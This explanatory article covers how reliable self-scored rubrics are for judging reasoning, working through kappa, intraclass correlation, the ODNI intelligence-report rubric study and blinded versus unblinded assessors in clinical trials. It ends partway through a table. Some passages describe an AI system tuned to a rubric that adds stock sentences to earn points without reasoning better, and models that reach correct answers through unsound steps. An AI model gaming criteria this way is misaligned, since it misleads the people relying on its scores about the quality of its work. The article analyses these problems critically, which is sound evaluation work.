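# Self-scored rubrics for judging AI reasoning: how reliable they are and what happens when designs are tuned to them

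## What a self-scored rubric is and how agreement between raters is measured

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points or levels, that a rater uses to score a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to judge the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some developers also use the scores to train those models. In their survey of the practice, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require that a rubric's criteria be explicit, organised, separable from one another and open to checking by a second evaluator.

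Self-scoring means that the person, team or model that produced the work, or designed the system behind it, also scores it. This is cheap and quick, which helps a developer who changes a system six times in an afternoon and cannot convene a panel of experts each time. But it also lets the person with the most to gain from a high score decide the score, so it is unclear how much the score reveals about the quality of the reasoning, compared with scores from several independent raters who do not know whose work they are reading.

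### Why reasoning needs a rubric

Much of what people ask of language models, such as strategic advice, can't be checked the way a sum can be checked against its answer or a program against its tests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) gives the usual case for rubrics: open-ended tasks often allow several valid responses and lack any objective signal of which is correct.

Even where an answer key exists, it covers only the final answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that scoring by final answers can inflate a model's apparent ability, because models sometimes reach the right answer through spurious inferences. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had human annotators label every step in 437 chains of reasoning that models had written while answering questions about supplied texts. A step counted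 as faithful if the text supported it or if it followed validly from the text. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. Pham and colleagues chose chains on which AI judges had disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases and not model output in general.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found that between 50% and 69% of their correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the study's cut-off for soundness. The percentage depends on the cut-off, and larger models may well do better. This can happen when a model has the answer before it starts reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls correct answers that follow a logically disconnected derivation "Miracle Steps". When the researchers made models give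 a final answer with no working, the correct answer was among the top candidates in 83% of the Miracle Step cases, which suggests that memorised answers are a large part of the explanation.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid using a human or AI judge by having models write proofs in a minimal formal language that a program can check. A program can't check advice and argument in ordinary prose this way, so a human or AI judge has to read the reasoning and grade it.

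### One developer, four roles

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that reads grant proposals for a small charity and argues for or against funding each one. She writes five criteria, each worth up to two points: the answer states its assumptions, uses evidence from the proposal, considers an alternative, draws conclusions that follow, and says how certain it is. She runs the assistant on ten old proposals and scores each answer from 0 to 10. The average is 6.4. The answers scored badly on alternatives and certainty, so she adds a line to the assistant's prompt (its standing instructions) telling it to discuss one alternative and state its confidence. She runs it on the same ten proposals again and scores the new answers, which average 7.6.

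The assistant may now reason better. It may also reason exactly as before and add two stock sentences that earn the points.

She did four jobs to get that 7.6. As designer, she wrote the prompt while looking at the rubric, so the new instruction repeats two of the criteria almost word for word. If she had tried six prompts and kept the one that scored highest, its score would also tend to be too high, because luck would have helped put it on top (the selection effect).

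She wrote the rubric, so she decided what counts and how much. An answer that misjudges the whole proposal can lose its two points for conclusions and still score 8 out of 10. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine ways a rubric can fail, including subjective wording, missing criteria, redundant criteria, and criteria that a response can meet without having the quality they are meant to measure. They also found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more weight to the less essential requirements. The "expert panel" that decided what was essential was a language model playing five personas, so the count depends on how well that model understood the tasks. Still, the error is easy to make, and even a rater who applies such a rubric exactly as written will reproduce it in the scores.

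When she scores the answers, she can be strict before lunch and lenient after it, or read "considers an alternative" more generously in the version she hopes is better. Her understanding of a criterion can also change as she reads more answers, which is called criteria drift. She chose the ten test proposals herself. Ten is a very small sample, and the proposals may be unusually easy or all of one kind. By the second round, she has adjusted the prompt to suit those ten in particular.

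Four different people doing these jobs would also make mistakes, but their mistakes might bias the results in different directions. If this developer favors tidy, well-signposted answers, that preference will shape the criteria, then the prompt, then the marks, and no step of the procedure would expose it.

### Reliability, validity and blinding

Reliability is how consistent scores are when different raters score the same work, or when the same rater scores it again later. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

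In *Better Together*, a study of a rubric for the reasoning in intelligence reports, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) address reliability first because whether the standards lead to better judgements is moot if different users apply them differently. They also note that consistent ratings may fail to capture the true quality of the reasoning. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

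A single rater can also be unreliable. McHugh's 2012 guide to rater agreement for medical researchers cites a study of people reading bone-density X-rays, in which each reader's reliability against their own repeat readings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The developer with her ten scores does not know where in that range she falls, because measuring agreement requires at least two sets of scores and she has only one.

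Agreement between several raters is better evidence, though raters can agree and all be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair Kohli had labels from 100 people and took the majority as correct. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On 319 pairs the nine were unanimous, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. (Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so a few of these "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not share.)

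Kohli converts the overlap into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in rubric scoring: AI judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Reading the criteria too literally, shared training and a tendency to avoid the top level could each contribute, but the study's data are not enough to separate these causes.

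Two raters can make the same mistake, so the percentage of the data on which they agree is not necessarily the percentage that is correct. McHugh's guide wrongly treats the two percentages as equal.

Blinded evaluation means that raters do not know which system, version or author a piece of work comes from. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), an AI judge, a language model instructed to grade outputs, was given the problem, the reference answer and the candidate answer. It was not told which experimental condition had produced the candidate or whether the candidate had passed verification. Our developer could similarly shuffle her twenty answers and remove the labels. She would probably still recognise the new ones, since each now contains a sentence about confidence, so someone else should do the rating. Blinding protects against bias from a rater's hopes and loyalties,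 but it does not correct a rubric that has the wrong criteria.

That requires external validation, which means checking the scores against a standard the developer does not control, such as independent experts' judgments, later outcomes or formal proof. The charity might ask experienced grant officers to assess the same arguments, or wait to see which projects delivered what they promised.

### Three scoring formats

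A numerical scale, such as the developer's 0 to 10, can record small improvements in an answer, which is useful to someone making small changes. But every rater needs a settled idea of what separates a 6 from a 7. McHugh notes that reliability gets harder to achieve as the distinctions get finer, and eleven levels require many distinctions. A scale can apply to the whole answer, which Chen and colleagues call holistic scoring, or to each dimension separately, which they call analytic scoring.

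Pass-or-fail scoring gives a yes or a no, either for the whole answer or for each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) uses yes-or-no criteria because graded scores require designing a scale and much more subjective calibration. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric scoring, leaves out continuous scores and instead has the judge choose from a short list of options, each with a number attached. Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't record degree, so an answer that barely considers an alternative gets the same yes as one that examines it in depth.

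In a comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to apply a scale consistently over a long session, and the method suits testing whether a new prompt beats an old one. But the better answer may still be poor. The number of comparisons also grows quickly when every pair is compared, and ranking ten answers this way takes 45.

The format affects which measure of agreement makes sense. Cohen's kappa is the usual statistic for pass-or-fail verdicts and for choices between two answers. Numerical scores usually call for a weighted form of kappa or the intraclass correlation.

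### Raw agreement and kappa

The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. Its defect is that raters who are not really discriminating will often agree by luck. The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. He had in mind the typical situation in which, in words that McHugh quotes, "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments", so that agreement is all anyone has to go on. In words, kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

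κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each category, the share of cases the first rater put there is multiplied by the share the second rater put there, and pₑ is the sum of these products (Gwet, 2008). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

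Take two raters who each pass 90 of 100 answers and who give the same verdict on 90 of them.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.90, which sounds impressive. By chance alone both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ = 0.82. Then

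κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

The table shows why 90% overstates the raters' agreement if the purpose is to find bad reasoning. Rater A failed ten answers, and rater B failed only five of those ten.

If each rater had passed 50 answers instead of 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on how common each verdict is, and it can fall close to zero when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied the checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item, they reached 97% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.027 (using Fleiss's version, which handles more than two raters). The low kappa does not show that the raters were careless, because nearly every extract got the same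 verdict and they had little chance to show that they could tell cases apart.

McHugh adds that the chance correction assumes raters guess on every item at rates that match their overall pass rates, which is seldom true because trained raters mostly don't guess. McHugh rightly recommends calculating both raw agreement and kappa, since raw agreement includes matches due to luck and kappa alone doesn't show how lopsided the ratings are. The ratings also have to be independent, because raters who confer before scoring can get a high kappa as a result of their discussion.

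Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is unsuitable for a 0 to 10 scale, where 7 against 8 is a quibble and 2 against 8 is a serious dispute. Weighted kappa counts disagreements by size:

κ(weighted) = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ)

In this formula, oᵢⱼ is the observed share of answers that the first rater scored i and the second scored j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. In the quadratic form, the penalty is (i − j)², so scores of 7 and 8 get a penalty of 1, while scores of 2 and 8 get a penalty of 36.

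### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a different place. Scores in a table vary for several reasons: the answers differ in quality, some raters are harsher than others, and there is a remainder made up of individual quirks and plain noise. The ICC is the share of all this variation that reflects differences between the answers. Write A for the variance between answers, R for the variance between raters and E for the remainder. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, give the formula for one rater's scores, here in simpler letters, as

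ICC(single) = A / (A + R + E)

and for the average of k raters as

ICC(average) = A / (A + (R + E) / k)

With A = 4, R = 1 and E = 3, the single-rater ICC is 4/8 = 0.50. Averaging the scores of three such raters raises it to 4 / (4 + 4/3) = 0.75. The ICC rises because the raters' individual errors partly cancel, even though each rater judges no better than before. The scores that fifteen people gave intelligence reports for Marcoci and colleagues show how large this gain can be in practice.

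Both figures are correct. The single-rater figure is the reliability of one person's score, and the average figure is the reliability of a panel's mean score. Koo and Li (2016) explain in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* that the choice between them depends on how the scoring will be done in practice. If one person will do the scoring, the single-rater figure applies, even when the reliability study had several raters. A developer who tests her rubric with a panel of five, reports the panel's ICC and then goes back to scoring alone overstates the reliability of her own scores.

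The formulas above measure absolute agreement, so a rater who is always two points harsher than a colleague lowers the result. A variant called consistency drops R and ignores such constant gaps. It works for ranking answers that the same raters have all scored, but if one person scores the old version and another scores the new one, the gap between the people looks like a gap between the versions. The ICC also falls when the answers are very similar. If A shrinks from 4 to 0.5 while R and E stay the same, the single-rater ICC drops from 0.50 to 0.11, even though the raters are just as careful. Small revisions of one prompt are likely to produce answers this similar.

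The ICC also does not detect an error that all the raters share. If they all overrate long answers, the formula includes the resulting score differences in A, as if they were real differences between the answers, and averaging the raters' scores does not remove the error.

### Where "good" and "substantial" come from

Papers often translate these coefficients into adjectives. The best-known scale for kappa is that of Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, who needed names for the results of one example about the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis and called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary". McHugh later proposed a stricter scale, and *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* applies the two to the same data. For the ICC, Marcoci and colleagues use bands that the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published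 in 1994, while Koo and Li suggest others and state that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. The same number can earn quite different praise:

| Value | Kappa, Landis and Koch | Kappa, McHugh | ICC, Cicchetti | ICC, Koo and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | moderate | weak | fair | poor |
| 0.62 | substantial | moderate | good | moderate |
| 0.78 | substantial | moderate | excellent | good |
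| 0.91 | almost perfect | almost perfect | excellent | excellent |

How much agreement is enough depends on what the scores are for. A kappa of 0.44 might be enough for picking out answers that deserve a second look, but it would be weak evidence that one system reasons better than another. The choice of coefficient matters as much as the choice of scale, and a developer who scores her own system usually chooses the coefficient too. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the agreement label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, and that someone who wants to defend a rating protocol could search for the most flattering one.

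## Fifteen raters score the reasoning in 64 intelligence reports

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that made the US intelligence agencies adopt common standards of reasoning and argument. Those standards, now in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require a report to describe the quality of its sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives, among other things. The charity's developer asked for much the same from her grant assistant, so it matters to her how consistently people can apply such criteria.

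The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, turned the standards into a rubric called the Rating Scale. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), the standards are used partly to grade a sample of each agency's reports, on a four-point scale for each standard. In the official procedure, as *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it, two raters assess a report and may agree on a joint score, which a third rater then checks. Nobody had published research on the rubric's reliability before 2017, when a group at the University of Melbourne began studying it. Van Gelder belongs to that group, which produced the study by Marcoci and colleagues.

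### The raters and the reports

Marcoci and colleagues used eight of the nine criteria, leaving out consistency with earlier reports because the test reports had no predecessors. For seven criteria, the rubric describes four levels of performance, from poor (0 points) to excellent (3 points), with notes and examples. The criterion on accurate judgments has three levels, worth 0 to 2 points. The maximum total is therefore 23, although the paper gives it as 31.

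The fifteen raters had finished or were doing research degrees in the arts or humanities and had experience marking essays, but none had used this rubric before. The 64 reports were answers to four invented intelligence problems, each supplied with all the information needed to solve it. Individuals and teams had written them while testing an online platform that the Melbourne group was building. The writers included members of the development team, junior intelligence analysts and people recruited through Facebook advertisements.

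The raters trained for two hours in groups of three. Each rater scored a sample report alone, then discussed it with their group to agree on a group score. The groups compared scores until everyone agreed on how to read the criteria. They did this with three reports and scored a fourth individually, and the lead researcher then checked whether their scores were close enough. Each rater then received a bound book of the 64 reports in random order and scored them over four supervised days, without discussing them with the other raters.

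By the end of the training, the researchers thought the raters understood the rubric in the same way. Yet the ICC for a single rater's total score was only 0.366, which is poor on Cicchetti's bands. Just over a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between the reports.

### More raters, steadier averages

Scores were much more reliable when averaged across raters. Marcoci and colleagues calculated the reliability of the mean score for every possible group of a given size, then averaged the results for that size. Reliability was 0.498 for two raters, 0.608 for three and 0.897 for all fifteen.

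A standard formula predicts this kind of gain. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict how reliable a test will become if it gets longer, and it works the same way if raters take the place of test questions. In the notation of *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, it is

ρₙ = n × ρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ₁)

where ρ₁ is the reliability of one rater and ρₙ is the reliability of the average of n raters. For three raters, this gives 3 × 0.366 / (1 + 2 × 0.366) = 1.098 / 1.732 = 0.634.

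| Raters | Predicted from 0.366 | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.768 | – |
| 15 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 |

The Spearman–Brown prediction for fifteen raters has to match the average ICC, so the match is not evidence that the formula works. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a study of dental chatbots, gives the equations for the single-rater and average ICCs. Both equations use the same quantities from the same table of scores, and applying Spearman–Brown to the single-rater equation produces the average one exactly.

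The smaller groups do test the formula, and their observed values are slightly lower than it predicts, probably because some pairs of raters agreed much better than others. For example, if the single-rater reliability is 0.10 in one pair and 0.60 in another, the formula gives reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.75 for the pairs' averages, and the mean of those is 0.47. Applying the formula to the mean single-rater reliability of 0.35 gives 0.52. The wide interval for two raters shows how much the reliability a developer gets by recruiting one colleague as a second rater depends on which colleague she recruits.

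The formula can also be used to calculate how many raters are needed to reach a target reliability. With a single-rater reliability of 0.366, reaching 0.80 takes seven raters and reaching 0.90 takes sixteen. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. However, adding raters does not remove an error that they all share.

### What training did and did not fix

Two smaller experiments with the same rubric, reported in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman), give some idea of what the training contributed. In the first, 41 postgraduate students had half an hour to read the rubric and then scored 27 reports, with three raters per report. The reliability of the three-rater average was 0.294. In the second, other students spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report in small groups before they worked alone. For the ten reports that had three raters, the reliability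 of the average was 0.612, almost the same as in the larger study.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the reports for the second experiment because raters had agreed least about them in the first, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat anyway. With only ten reports, the 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.89. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman call the effect of training on reliability negligible for people rating on their own, and conclude that no analyst working alone should produce an assessment with this rubric.

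### What the raters found ambiguous or missing

After scoring in the larger study, the raters filled in a questionnaire and spent three hours in a group discussion. Their most serious complaint was "box-ticking", meaning that the rubric gave marks for the presence of a feature, whatever its quality. One rater felt that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another pointed out that a box-ticker might rate very weak evidence "good", while a rater who cared about quality would call it poor. Two conscientious raters can therefore score the same paragraph differently because they disagree about how far to go beyond the rubric's wording.

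The levels were also hard to tell apart. A rater could call one sentence of explanation little detail, but three or four sentences fell between "fair" and "good", where the rubric had no level. Some criteria combined several qualities that a report may handle very differently, such as how it describes its sources and how it describes its methods. Others overlapped, so a report that separated evidence from assumptions well usually did well on alternatives too.

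The rubric also didn't check whether a report addressed the question, so a report could score highly with a clear message that didn't. It also gave writers a reason not to explain their uncertainty, because a report that stated a probability without explaining it got a "fair", while one that tried to explain it and made a mistake could lose marks. A developer who tunes an AI system to such a criterion may end up with confidence figures that have no reasoning behind them.

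The criterion on visual information caused the most trouble. Raters had to judge whether a report used effective visuals "where appropriate", and decide for themselves whether a reasoning problem called for any. Scores on this criterion had almost no relation to scores on the others (a correlation of 0.09). Removing it raised the reliability of three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.759 for three raters corresponds to about 0.51 for one. Marcoci and colleagues used the same 64 reports to identify the bad criterion and to measure the gain from removing it, so a new set of reports might show a smaller gain. Even so, checking whether each criterion suits the task takes little effort, and rubric writers should do it before recruiting more raters.

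The rubric also didn't say how to combine the criteria into a total. Some raters had their own views about which criteria mattered more, and these could influence their marks. When Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman replaced simple addition with a scheme that gave more weight to evidence and reasoning, the reliability of the same ratings from trained raters fell from 0.612 to 0.491. Van Gelder discusses multiplying the scores instead of adding them, so that terrible logic reduces the total to zero, but then a report with no charts could also get zero. Another option is to require an "excellent" report to be excellent in logic and at least good in everything else.

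The Melbourne group has since developed an alternative called the Reasoning Stress Test. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence*, a call for volunteers to compare the two methods, explains that the test's raters look for particular flaws instead of checking for every virtue.

### How far off one score can be

An ICC has no units, so it does not tell a developer how many points a score may be off. For that she needs the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between one rater's score and the average that many raters would give the same answer. It follows directly from the definition of reliability. If 36.6% of the variance in scores is real, the other 63.4% is error. Multiplying that share by the total variance gives the error variance, and the square root converts it back into points. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, a paper written mainly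 for brain-imaging researchers, gives the result as

SEM = s × √(1 − reliability)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the scores on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 1.5. This is a realistic figure: when platform users rated 40 of the Melbourne reports on a 100-point scale, the standard deviation was 14.45. With a reliability of 0.366, the standard error is

1.5 × √0.634 ≈ 1.2 points

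An answer that gets a 7 could easily deserve a 6 or an 8. The real differences between answers have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points (1.5 × √0.366), which is smaller than the error.

Comparing two answers is harder still, because both scores contain error. The error of the difference is √2 times as large, and a 95% standard of confidence multiplies it by another 1.96:

smallest detectable difference = √2 × 1.96 × 1.2 ≈ 3.3 points

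By this standard, a single rater who gives one answer a 5 and another an 8 has not shown that the second is better. A gap of 3.3 points would be enough, but if the answers' real quality follows a bell curve, only about one pair in a hundred will differ by that much.

The detectable difference of 3.3 points is somewhat too high if the same person scores both answers, because the rater's constant strictness then cancels out. If strictness made up a third of the error variance, the detectable difference would be 2.7 points. Averaging the scores of three raters lowers the 3.3 points to about 1.9, and averaging fifteen lowers it to 0.9.

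The smaller experiments provide a rough check on these numbers. Before training, two students scoring the same report differed by an average of 5.4 points out of 24. After training they differed by 4.1, or 1.7 points on a 0 to 10 scale. A standard error of 1.2 implies an average gap of about 1.3, so the calculation does not overstate how much people disagree.

Averaging over many answers also reduces the error. For the mean of ten answers, the detectable difference is 3.3 / √10, or about 1.0, so the developer's rise from 6.4 to 7.6 would just exceed it. But the formula assumes her errors are random. If she scores every answer from the new version slightly too generously, averaging won't remove that bias, however many answers she scores.

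### Does this carry over to AI output?

People wrote the 64 reports, so raters might find it easier or harder to agree about text from a language model. Two later studies, each with three raters per item, measured human agreement on AI output.

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models read interviews with mathematics teachers and state in one sentence what a speaker was trying to express. Trained raters scored 60 of these sentences from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The single-rater ICC was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. The ICC for the average of three raters ranged from 0.744 to 0.782.

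These values are higher than 0.366, but the studies used different forms of the ICC. Han and colleagues used a form that normally ignores constant differences in strictness between raters, while the Melbourne figure counts them as error. The form Han and colleagues used also assumes that the same raters score every item, but in their study three of the four raters scored each item, in rotation. Their raters also had an easier task, since there is less to disagree about in a single sentence than in a whole report. Agreement of around 0.5 on such short texts therefore does not suggest that AI output is much easier to judge.

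Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) report much higher figures in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*. They had 21 computer science students assess the reasoning that six models produced for 100 programming tasks. The ICCs were 0.926 for efficiency, 0.934 for logical consistency and 0.863 for completeness. These are reliabilities of the average of three raters, so they should not be compared directly with 0.366. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse gives single-rater reliabilities of about 0.81, 0.83 and 0.68.

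| Study | What raters judged | One rater | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoci and colleagues | Whole reports, eight criteria added up | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Han and colleagues | Single sentences, 1 to 5 per criterion | 0.49 to 0.55 | 0.74 to 0.78 |
| Xue and colleagues | Steps and requirements, yes or no | 0.68 to 0.83 (calculated) | 0.86 to 0.93 |

Even after the conversion, the programming study shows far better agreement. Training can't be the reason, because its raters had only about ten minutes of it. The format of the task probably mattered most. The researchers prompted the models to set out their reasoning in numbered steps, and raters decided whether each step was essential and whether it followed from the steps before. Raters also listed the requirements in the problem and marked each one as addressed or not. Each score was the proportion of favourable marks, so nobody had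 to decide what separates a "fair" argument from a "good" one. Agreement was lowest for completeness, where raters had to list the requirements themselves and could count them differently. In the paper's worked example, there are four named requirements and one is unmet, yet the score is 4/5.

The mix of models may also have raised the ICC. Gemini 2.5 Flash often broke off in the middle of its reasoning, and its efficiency scores averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.36. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Raters can easily agree that a truncated chain is worse than a finished one, but chains produced by two versions of one prompt seldom differ that much.

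Despite the high agreement, the scores were not a good guide to whether the programs worked, either. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 0.99 for completeness and 0.97 for consistency, but its code passed only 14% of the hard tasks and 37% of the others. Across all the models, completeness correlated only weakly with failure (−0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on the rest).

### Were the highly rated reports more accurate?

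Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether reports with high scores reached better conclusions. The rubric has a criterion called "makes accurate judgments and assessments", but its levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how a report states its judgment more than whether the judgment is right. Scores on this criterion correlated only weakly with scores on the other criteria (0.19).

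The smaller experiments compared the students' scores with those of supposed experts, and the correlation was 0.61 after training. The experts were members of the Melbourne research team rating reports that their own group had written on its own platform, so their ratings are a useful second opinion but not an external standard.

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023), used problems with known answers but replaced the rubric with a simple choice. Raters read two written arguments about the same problem and chose which team had justified its answer better. When the two answers differed in accuracy, six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning preferred the argument for the more accurate one 74.4% of the time, and untrained online workers did so 62.2% of the time.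 Guessing would give 50%, so judgments of reasoning carry some information about accuracy. The experts may have succeeded partly by solving the problems themselves, which is often impossible with strategic advice.

On one probability problem, the experts did worse than guessing, choosing the argument for the more accurate answer only 44% of the time. Teams had to find the probability that a person without a flying licence came from group A rather than group B. Each group had 100 people, and 20% of group A and 60% of group B had a licence. One team defined its terms, stated Bayes' theorem and showed its working, but its answer of 25% was the probability for someone with a licence. Another team counted the 120 people without a licence, noted that 80 of them were in group A, and correctly answered 67%. A rubric that gives points for stated assumptions and an explicit method could easily score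 the wrong answer higher.

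## Clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors scored the same patients

The Melbourne raters had no obvious stake in which reports scored well, but a developer scoring her own system has a stake in the result. To measure how much this matters, researchers need scores for the same work from both raters who know which version is which and raters who don't.

A randomised clinical trial assigns patients by chance to a new treatment or to a control group, and an assessor then judges how each patient did. In a small number of trials, a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. A systematic gap between their verdicts therefore comes from the assessment, not from the treatment.

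### What the unblinded assessors saw

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated the odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower figure makes the treatment look better. They then divided the odds ratio from the unblinded verdicts by the one from the blinded verdicts. The average was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so the odds ratio was on average 36% lower with unblinded assessors, which exaggerated the treatment's benefit.

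An unblinded assessor can substantially exaggerate a treatment's effect by judging very few patients differently. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and the blinded assessor counts 20 failures with the treatment and 30 without it. The odds ratio is (20/80) / (30/70) = 0.58. The unblinded assessor agrees about everyone except six treated patients, whom she counts as successes. Her odds ratio is (14/86) / (30/70) = 0.38, which is 0.65 times the blinded assessor's. This exaggeration is about as large as the average in the real trials, although the two assessors agree on 97% of the patients. In the real trials, reversing a median of 3% of the verdicts would have removed the bias.

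The assessors actually disagreed more often than that. In the 12 trials with data, they agreed on a median of 78% of patients, but many of the disagreements cancelled out. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treatment groups and 18% fewer in the control groups, so they were lenient towards all patients but more so towards the treated ones. A developer who scores both versions of her assistant generously may therefore think she is being fair while still favouring the new one.

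The bias seemed larger for more subjective outcomes, but the evidence is weak. The ratio was 0.55 in the 17 trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 in the five with moderately subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). (These counts total 22, one more than the number of trials.) No trial had a clearly objective outcome such as death. The bias was no greater where the unblinded assessors were more involved in running the trial, although the researchers could only rate involvement roughly.

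Scores on a scale are closer to a 0 to 10 rubric. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects on such scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.40). This figure comes from a 2013 analysis of 16 trials with 2,854 patients, in which unblinded assessors made the treatments look 68% more effective than blinded assessors did (interval 14% to 230%). Again, the more subjective outcomes showed more bias, but the difference was not significant. On a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, an exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations is about a third of a point. The trial with the most bias used a scale with a reported ICC of 0.87, so a reliable scale does not prevent bias from a rater's hopes.

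Individual trials varied widely around these averages. In the yes-or-no trials, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. One trial compared a new pill for an eye infection with the same drug given through a drip, and its unblinded assessors strongly favoured the drip, perhaps because they expected the established method to work better. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 36% as a correction factor, since nobody can predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a single trial. *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, an updated analysis of 66 trials by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, puts the average exaggeration at 29%.

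### The study that found no average difference

The largest piece of contrary evidence is the MetaBLIND study, by a group that includes Hróbjartsson. Published as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), it compared different trials of similar treatments, some blinded and some not. The 1,153 trials came from 142 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials on one question. The part about assessors covered 397 trials with subjective outcomes, half of them with blinded assessors. The ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. As outcomes became more subjective, the ratio if anything rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.10, whereas observer bias would make it fall.

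Similarly, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for the side effects of drugs, meaning no average difference between blinded and unblinded trials. Even comparisons of two assessors within one trial don't always show bias. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* describes three earlier studies of whether tumours responded to treatment. The trials' own investigators overestimated the response in one study, and the other two showed no sign of overestimation.

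Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled the research on both designs.

| Source | What it compares | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
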